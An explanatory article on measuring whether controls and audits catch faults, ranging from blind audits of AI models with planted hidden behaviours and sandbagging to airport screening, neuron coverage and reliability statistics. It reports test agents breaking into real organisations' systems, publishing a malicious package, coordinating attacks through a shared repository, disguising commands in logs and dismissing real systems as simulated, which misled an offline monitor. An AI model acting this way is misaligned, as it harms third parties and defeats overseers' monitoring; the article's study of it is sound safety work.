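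The difference between kinds of fault is more useful. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh removed a tool that an agent needed, the three smaller suites caught the fault between 71% and 100% of the time, because the agent could no longer do its job. When they gave an agent permission to use a forbidden tool, the same suites caught the fault between 49% and 62% of the time, because the agent still worked and most tests didn't involve forbidden actions. Catch rates were lowest, at 19% to 28%, when they deleted a restriction without granting permission. Those misses matter less, because in this setup the agent still couldn't use the tool.

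The agents all ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a different model might try forbidden actions more or less often. But a tester can check whether forbidden actions are blocked without waiting for an agent to try one. The full suite has a test for each of the 248 forbidden combinations of agent and tool, and these make up more than 60% of its tests. A tester can check the company's approval rule in the same way, by attempting an unapproved action that the rule should block.

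### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can also plant a fault in the AI model itself, by training it to misbehave in a particular way, and then ask auditors who don't know what the fault is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit of a model that its researchers had trained to have a hidden objective, and three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This showed that such an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model give only a rough catch rate, with a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. In July 2025, an automated auditor found seven of ten implanted behaviours (Anthropic, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*).

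Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection, AuditBench, of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with two methods of training the model not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

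With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. The implanting method mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An auditor who had practised only on the easiest group would expect a success rate more than twice what they would achieve on the hardest.

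An auditor can also achieve a high catch rate by accusing every model, so a good blind audit includes some models without the flaw. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. The other three were harmless, but the team had given them odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had caught one of the two sandbaggers, a catch rate of 50%, but had wrongly accused all three harmless models, so they had judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

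Anthropic's auditors did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. Bowman, who normally reviews the company's models before release, received these three models and two harmless ones, along with reports from an automated auditor. He identified all five correctly within two hours.

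The automated auditor by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage. But its average scores and overall summary did not, because the harmless models also behaved badly fairly often. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A board that received only the averages would have missed two saboteurs that the tests had already caught.

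*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of models that predict death or disability after a stroke. Liu and Yang planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models and left eight others clean. GPT-6 Astra could only send in patient data and see the predictions. Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that the tool's error messages exposed the code that added the flaw, and fixed this.

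GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so Liu and Yang counted the 72 runs as 24 results and reported an interval of 80% to 99%. Counting them as 72 independent results would have given 88% to 99%. The one flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, and about 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. On clean models it listed an average of 17 problems per run. Someone who uses such an auditor therefore needs a way to check each report, and 96% measures only how often the serious flaw is somewhere on the list. (It was almost always the first item.)

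### Airport screening

Airports show how far a catch rate can differ from coverage. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires all passengers and their bags to go through screening before they reach the gates, according to *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Coverage, the share of passengers screened, should therefore be close to 100%.

In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security inspectors, posing as passengers at dozens of airports, had carried weapons and fake explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* first reported the figure, and government officials confirmed it for CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). The department's inspector general withheld the number of tests and the results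 from its public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). If the reported figure is right, screeners caught about 4% of the attempts, with a 95% interval from 1% to 12%.

In one test, an inspector set off an alarm. Screeners stopped him and patted him down but missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A record of which controls operated would show a working detector and a completed search.

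The inspectors were trying to evade detection, so an ordinary passenger with a forgotten pocket knife might be easier to catch. Results may have improved slightly by 2017, when screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time in another round of tests. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who, when asked whether the failure rate was 80%, said that was "in the ballpark."

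Catch rates can be unreliable too, depending on who runs the tests. In 2016, GAO found that detection rates from an earlier TSA programme were unreliable. TSA then had airport staff and headquarters staff run the same covert tests to compare their results, but in 2019 GAO concluded that TSA still could not ensure the quality of the tests run by airports. TSA was also slow to act on what its tests found. Its inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for fixing them, but none had been formally resolved by September 2018.

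### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that this is a problem for AI models. They re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models, which scored 86% as well as the original model on general conversation and 47% as well on the naturalness of their reasoning.

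Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method and tried nine tools for discovering the rule. One tool, which translates a model's internal activity into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so the damage may have made the tool look worse than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting may also make flaws easier to find than those that develop naturally, because narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues say real sandbagging might be easier to detect if the model reasons about it openly, or harder if the model adapts to the auditors. Simply lowering these catch rates therefore would not correct them.

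The objection is much weaker for organisational controls, because the planted flaw can be the same as the real one. Someone who switches off an approval rule for a test produces the same fault as an engineer who switches it off by mistake. Kahani and Bagherzadeh based their faults on kinds found in the code and problem reports of agent software, and *Generated Evaluation Suites* models its faults on documented failures. This makes the faults more realistic, but a company that plants only past failures learns little about new ones. Even in ordinary software, where researchers have many past bugs to study, the mutants that Just and colleagues generated matched only 73% of the real faults.

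A low catch rate is also informative when the flaws are artificial. If the company's tests fail to detect that an approval rule is switched off, they will almost certainly miss one that fails for one payment in a thousand. A high catch rate supports a narrower conclusion. For example, Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably detect a current model that sabotages openly, and they list detecting concealed sabotage as future work.

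Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on models with many kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind will produce models most like future ones. A company can test its controls the same way and report the catch rate for each kind of flaw, because planting more flaws that are easy to catch would inflate a single average.

Testers may also do better because they know what to look for. Liu and Yang told the AI which three kinds of problem to report, and acknowledge that their study doesn't show what it would find otherwise. A company's testers could likewise learn that every drill involves a disabled rule. Switching off existing controls also can't show whether testers would notice a control that the company never had. To find a missing control, the company could ask an outsider to cause a particular harm by any route, as the airport inspectors did with their fake explosives.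 For example, the outsider could try to get a made-up customer's bank details out of the system.

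## How far a passed test of an AI system carries over to its use

Even a test that can detect a fault shows only how a system behaved during the test, on the inputs the testers chose. For the approval program, this is enough. A tester can try all 20 combinations of score and approval, the program always gives the same answer to the same input, and it changes only when a programmer edits it. An AI agent has none of these properties, so a passed test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that agents under test had broken into real computer systems, and the investigations that followed measured several of the reasons why a passed test is weaker evidence for an agent.

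### Agents without internet access, according to the prompt

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that each began as an exercise in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, four models got into real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target.

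A list of controls would include the network barrier, and anyone who checked it by reading the prompt would have found it clearly documented. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The company writes that carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

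For that review, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August a fourth incident, from January, turned up in them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI's incident involved a different kind of isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were "meant to be fully isolated from one another". But they all installed software from the same package repository, which, as METR understands it, nobody had explicitly designed to keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board, and about 700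 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

Anthropic's barrier would have worked if the connection had been closed as described, so it failed in operation. The fault in OpenAI's barrier was its design, which relied on a tool that wasn't built for the purpose. OpenAI's logs were also less reliable than they looked, because in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands as different ones, though only on a small scale. An auditor who checked only that every run had a transcript would have passed the logging control.

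A company can test a network barrier fairly easily. Before each run, an engineer can try to open an outside web page from every machine the agent can use. The result carries over well to the run, provided nobody changes the configuration in between. It is much harder to test whether the model would behave well if the barrier failed or there were none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

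### A model that stopped once

One of the incidents initially looked encouraging. Partway through its attack, an internal research model at Anthropic identified the target as real and stopped without being told to. In July, Anthropic noted that this model was the most recent of the three then known to be involved. It warned against drawing conclusions from isolated cases, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving more appropriately.

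For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed the transcript many times from the point where the model had stopped. It stopped again in only about 5.5% of the replays. A tester who had watched the original run would have recorded a pass for something the model does about one time in 18. The replays are good evidence that the original outcome was lucky, though they don't reproduce the incident exactly, because another Claude model had to imitate the outside systems' responses.

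Runs differ because a language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, and one different choice can send a long task in another direction. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, even for a model with a relatively low failure rate. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 12%. At that rate, a single run would show no such action 88% of the time, five runs in a row 53% of the time, and 20 runs in a row 8% of the time. It takes repeated passes to put a useful upper limit on the failure rate.

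### The same reminder, three turns earlier

An agent's input consists of its instructions, the emails and files it has opened, and the record of its earlier actions. Even a 50-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take 10¹⁵⁰ forms, although most would be nonsense. Testers can only try a sample and assume that the agent will treat similar inputs alike. Testers of ordinary programs make the same assumption when they use equivalence partitioning, but they can usually tell from the written requirements which inputs belong together.

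For a language model, inputs that look equivalent may not be. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers varied how many turns the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the harmful step:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
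| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

A tester who always placed the reminder last would conclude that the model usually obeys it. In practice, an operator is more likely to put such a rule at the start, and runs can be long (the Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions). The trend over the first three turns isn't reassuring, though the experiment doesn't show how much effect a reminder has after hundreds of turns.

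It can also be hard to guess which details matter. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a domain record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had already acknowledged that the company was real but had assumed that the attack was allowed. Testers who varied only how realistic the target looked would have missed the much larger effect of stating that access was not permitted.

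Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but says it had never tested them on a task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has now added such a test, and thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

### Counting neurons instead of inputs

Since nobody can list all the inputs, some researchers have tried to measure how much of the model a test suite uses. A neural network consists largely of units called neurons, each of which calculates a number from the numbers it receives. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

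neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold for at least one input ÷ all neurons

The choice of threshold has a large effect on neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. Four of them are covered at a threshold of 0 (67%), but only one at a threshold of 0.75 (17%).

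*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring the share of a network's neurons that tests activate, because code coverage is useless for neural networks. A programmer writes the code that runs the network, but the network learns its rules from data. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues reasoned that the other neurons might contain rules that nobody had tested.

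DeepXplore altered images to raise neuron coverage (the share of a network's neurons activated in testing) and to make similar networks disagree. If one driving network turned left and the others turned right, at least one was probably wrong, so testers could find likely errors without labeling the correct answer for each image. The method found thousands of errors, including one in which a network steered into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. But because the software was also searching for disagreements, these results don't show how much neuron coverage contributed.

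In 2020, two studies tested the idea more directly. In one, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that process images, and checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage contained more images that fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images. They warn against generating tests to increase neuron coverage, though they don't claim that the measure is useless. Their results resemble those for ordinary software, where tests generated to reach a coverage target often did no better than random ones.

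Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on test inputs with different levels of coverage and found that higher coverage did not consistently produce better networks. They suggest that neurons are a poor equivalent of program statements. A test that runs a new statement exercises new functionality, but a single active neuron may mean little by itself, because the network's behaviour may depend on the pattern across all its neurons. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

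These early studies mostly used small networks for images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, repeated the exercise on language models. They gave each model 5,000 inputs that it answered correctly and measured its neuron coverage at three thresholds:

| Threshold | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 97% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 70% | 37% |

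BERT reached 100% at the lowest threshold without giving a wrong answer. But Ren and colleagues made small changes to the same inputs until they had an equal number that the model got wrong. In one case, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" was enough to cause an error.

Adding these inputs usually increased neuron coverage, except where it was already close to 100%. But adding the same number of harmless misspellings increased it almost as much, with an average difference of only 0.32%. Coverage therefore rose with new inputs but hardly distinguished those that produced wrong answers from harmless ones. It was better at measuring variety, and in 44 of 56 comparisons it correctly ranked a varied set of inputs above sets made by slightly altering a few originals. A tester could use it to detect repetition in a large test suite. The models tested are old, and Ren and colleagues point out that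 large models require a lot of computation to measure.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron coverage differed significantly between ordinary questions and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. A detector based on neuron activity told the two apart with 93.61% accuracy. The detector is a promising way to monitor individual questions, but these results don't show that a test suite with higher coverage would find more of a model's faults.

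Researchers have also tried to replace neuron coverage with better measures. A leading one, NLC, measures how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests.

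The paper that introduced NLC deals with this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so nobody can convert it into a percentage of the model tested.

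### A new model or a new prompt

Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. Anthropic ran eight of its models through the simulated exercise with no permitted solution. It also gave them other technical tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain them:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
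|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Suppose the invented company had tested its agent with Opus 4.7 and then switched to Opus 4.8. Attempts to leave the sandbox were less common with Opus 4.8, but severely harmful actions were more common, so repeating only the sandbox test would have given the wrong impression. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order of the models, because the results depend on how an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The difference between 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for its successor is too large for this caution to matter much.

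Developers can miss such a change even when they test for it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without practice on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the random variation that Anthropic had previously seen between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out this training a mistake, which probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

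A change to the prompt can matter as much as a change of model, as the operator's note to Opus 4.7 showed. Companies edit prompts often, and they may not think that adding a sentence changes the system. Models also change quickly. Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and had Opus 5 by September, so a certificate with yearly audits could outlast several models. A test result for an agent should include the model version and the prompt, and the company should repeat the test when either one changes.

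A test result can also become outdated even if the company changes nothing, because defences that did well in their developers' own tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. The usual concern is that it will behave better than in real use, and Anthropic lists this among the reasons auditing may become harder. In the simulated exercise, recognition seemed to have the opposite effect. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model said that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people or organisations it encountered as bots or actors.

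The models were right that the exercise was a simulation, so the test may exaggerate how often they would cause harm in a setting they recognised as real. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation, and it was wrong. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this mistake, because so many training tasks are simulations that a model may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

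Testers can't adjust a result to allow for the model recognizing that it is being tested, because recognition could have raised or lowered the result. Asking the model what it believed is not a reliable solution. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether the model's actions might be affecting real systems, the model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time. When the question included a promise that the operators would not read the answer, the rate rose to 27%. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the models' statements about being in a simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

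The same statements also made a control less effective. Anthropic ran the transcripts through an offline monitor, which uses an AI model to look for sabotage and recklessness afterwards. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. A company that had tried this monitor only on the Opus 4.7 transcript would have recorded the monitor as tested and passed.

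## How to get from tested controls to a probability of harm

To estimate how much harm its agent might do, a company needs to know how often each control fails on demand, meaning when the company needs it. Control coverage doesn't measure that rate or the other things the company needs to know: how often it needs each control, how much harm a failure would cause, and whether other controls would fail at the same time.

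### What a run of passes can rule out

Suppose a tester makes 60 attempts to get an unapproved action past the approval rule, and the rule blocks every one. The rule might never fail, but it might also fail 1% of the time, because a rule with that failure rate would still block all 60 attempts in about 55% of such tests. It is very unlikely to fail 10% of the time, because it would then block all 60 in only about one in 550 such tests.

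If *p* is the chance of failure at each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest *p* left is the 95% upper bound, and for more than about 30 attempts it is very close to

upper bound = 3/n

The last column of this table shows how many failures a day the test results can't rule out if people use a service ten million times a day and every use depends on the control:

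| Attempts, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9.5 million |
| 25 | 11% | 1.1 million |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Most uses of an AI service don't depend on a given control. If only one in 10,000 does, a 0.3% upper bound on the control's failure rate allows three failures a day instead of 30,000. The true rate may also be far below the bound, or zero.

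But the bound can be too low if the tests miss failures. If they detect only half of them, 60 passes give a bound of about 10% instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use, which is often doubtful for an AI agent.

Auditors work with the top half of this table. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an AICPA guide, gives an upper bound of 11.3% for 25 items with no failures, and 17.7% if one fails. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked six large accounting firms how they choose their samples. Most firms planned for no failures, tolerated a failure rate between 5% and 10%, and wanted 90% or 95% confidence. These choices lead to samples of 22 to 59 items.

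In its *Financial Audit Manual*, GAO (2026) recommends testing 45 items. If none fail, the auditor can be 90% confident that the control fails no more than 5% of the time. GAO considers 90% enough because auditors also learn about controls in other ways, such as checking the transactions themselves. That reasoning makes sense for a finance department, where a missed approval often leaves a wrong figure that someone can find and correct, but less sense for an agent that could publish customers' bank details, because checking the records later can't undo the disclosure.

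Some auditors enlarge the sample when they find a failure. Linford & Co, a firm that carries out SOC 2 examinations, gives the example of checking whether employees attended security training. The auditor starts with 25 people, extends the sample to 40 after one failure and to 60 after another, and fails the control only after a third failure. A control that fails for 10% of people would pass this procedure about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 14 if the auditor stopped at 25 and accepted no failures. GAO tells its auditors not to add items to a failed sample and then judge the result by the original table.

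For a monthly control, Linford & Co tests three months of the year. If a manager had skipped four of the twelve monthly reviews, the auditor would still have a 25% chance of picking three months in which the manager did the review.

### 95% coverage with and without the control that matters

Suppose the company tried each of its 95 tested controls only once, and all 95 passed. We can then be 95% confident that the controls' average failure rate is no more than about 3%. But a single pass is very little evidence about any one control, and one control may be much more important than the rest.

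*Residual risk*, the expected harm that remains with the controls in place, takes this into account. For each hazard, the company multiplies how often the hazard arises by the loss it would cause and by the probability that the controls fail. Then it adds up the results:

residual risk = sum over all hazards of (frequency × loss × probability that the controls fail)

Suppose each of the 100 controls guards against one hazard, and each hazard arises once a year. Ninety-nine of the hazards, such as a duplicate payment, would cost $10,000 if the control failed. The last, an emptied bank account, would cost $50 million. Tested controls fail 1% of the times they are needed, because the company repaired the faults it found, and untested controls fail 20% of the time.

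If the company has tested 95 controls, including the one that protects the bank account, its expected loss for the year is:

- 94 small hazards with tested controls: 94 × $10,000 × 1% = $9,400
- 5 small hazards with untested controls: 5 × $10,000 × 20% = $10,000
- the bank account: $50,000,000 × 1% = $500,000

The total is $519,400. The same calculation for other choices of controls gives very different results:

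| Controls tested | Coverage | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| All except the one for the bank account | 99% | $10,009,900 |
| 95, without the one for the bank account | 95% | $10,017,500 |
| 95, with the one for the bank account | 95% | $519,400 |
| 60, with the one for the bank account | 60% | $585,900 |
| Only the one for the bank account | 1% | $698,000 |

A company with 1% coverage can therefore face a much smaller expected loss than a company with 99%. Testing and repairing any one control raises coverage by one percentage point, but it lowers the expected annual loss by $1,900 for an ordinary control and by $9.5 million for the bank account's control.

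In practice nobody knows the losses this precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide what to test. Testing 60 controls, including the one for the bank account, is better than testing 95 without it if an emptied account would cost more than $360,000.

The failure rates are harder to justify. To show with 95% confidence that a control fails no more than 1% of the time, the company needs about 300 attempts without a failure. After 25 attempts without a failure, it can't rule out a failure rate of 11.3%, so the expected loss from the bank account alone could reach $5.65 million.

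An expected loss also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. A company with an expected loss of $519,400 will lose very little in most years and $50 million in about one year out of 100. Its chance of losing the $50 million at least once in five years is 5% if it tests the control for the bank account and 67% if it never does. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should look at this probability as well as the expected loss.

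### Controls that fail together

Many hazards have more than one control. For example, an email might have to get past both an output filter and an employee to leak a customer's bank details. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails when the first has failed.

If each fails 10% of the time and they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If the same cause is behind every failure, both fail 10% of the time. (The figure could even be below 1%, if each control is especially good at catching what the other misses.)

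AI controls can easily fail for the same reason. Two filters may run on the same language model, or an employee may approve actions based on a summary that the agent wrote. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems, its mistaken claim that they were simulated led the offline monitor to miss nearly all of the attack.

Engineers often describe this with a *beta factor*, the share of a control's failures that come from a cause affecting both controls:

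| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% |

Common causes matter more when the controls are reliable. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the probability that both controls fail nearly doubles in the middle column and is about 11 times as high in the last. Suppose the company adds a second control, which also fails 1% of the time, to its bank account. The expected loss from this hazard falls from $500,000 to $5,000 if the two controls are independent, but only to about $54,000 if a tenth of their failures have a common cause.

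Controls can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose a fifth of the messages that two filters should block are in a language that both handle badly. Each filter misses half of those messages, independently of the other, and catches all the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall, but 5% get past both, which is five times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

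Knight and Leveson found this kind of dependence in real programs. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the experiment tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini still conclude from experiments like this one that using several versions makes a system more reliable, but by much less than independence would imply.

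Assuming that failures are independent can greatly change a risk estimate. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two of them are wrong. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the system's probability of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

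A company can estimate how dependent two controls are by recording the result of each one separately in every trial. To show that the second control fails in no more than about 5% of the trials where the first fails, the company needs about 60 such trials in which the second never fails. If the first control fails 10% of the time, that takes about 600 trials in total.

### Diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508

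Safety engineers do use one coverage figure, called *diagnostic coverage*, to calculate risk. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a plant in an emergency. These systems often test themselves, for example by comparing two signals that should agree. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect, weighted by how often each failure happens.

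IEC (1999), the final draft of the standard's second part, sets out the calculation. Engineers list the ways in which each component can fail and estimate how often each failure happens. They separate the safe failures, such as an unnecessary shutdown, from the dangerous ones, such as being unable to shut down. Then they estimate what fraction of the dangerous failures the diagnostic tests will detect:

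diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

Suppose a shutdown system has ten components. Nine of them each fail dangerously 10 times per billion hours, and the tenth does so 910 times per billion hours. The engineers can have the diagnostic tests check either the nine reliable components or only the unreliable one:

| Components checked | Share of components | Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per billion hours | Probability of failure on demand |
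|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine reliable ones | 90% | 9% | 910 | 0.4% |
| The unreliable one | 10% | 91% | 90 | 0.04% |

The last column assumes that a yearly inspection finds and repairs every failure the diagnostic tests missed. An undetected failure then lasts half a year (4,380 hours) on average, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly the rate of undetected failures multiplied by 4,380 hours. The company can use this probability directly in the formula for residual risk, which it can't do with the 90% or the 10%.

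The calculation assumes that the system stays safe once a test has detected a failure. A monitor that writes an alert to a log nobody reads would therefore get no credit for diagnostic coverage. The draft also requires testing with planted faults when a system needs coverage of 90% or more.

Some failures escape both the automatic tests and the inspections. *Functional safety* (2015) gives inspections their own coverage figure and separately counts the failures they miss, which are revealed only by a real demand on the system. If automatic tests detect 90% of dangerous failures and inspections find 90% of the rest, 1% remain hidden until someone needs the system. Because inspections don't find these failures, they go unrepaired and can accumulate for as long as the system is in use.

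Nobody could calculate a comparable figure for most AI controls today. The standard uses diagnostic coverage for random hardware failures, and engineers can take the failure rates of common components from industry data. No similar data exist on how often an output filter misses a leak or an employee approves a bad payment. A company could still apply the basic idea by weighting its controls by estimated loss, even if it has to guess the weights.

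### Failure rates too low to measure by testing

For some hazards, even a very low failure rate is too high. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

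They ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after it has run for *t* hours without failing. Under their assumptions, it has a 50% chance of running for at least another *t* hours without failing. To give the program a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, a tester would first have to watch it run that long without failing, about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to show up first and the ones that remain are rarer. In test data from a command and control system, the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 time units, while the total amount of testing rose nearly twelvefold.

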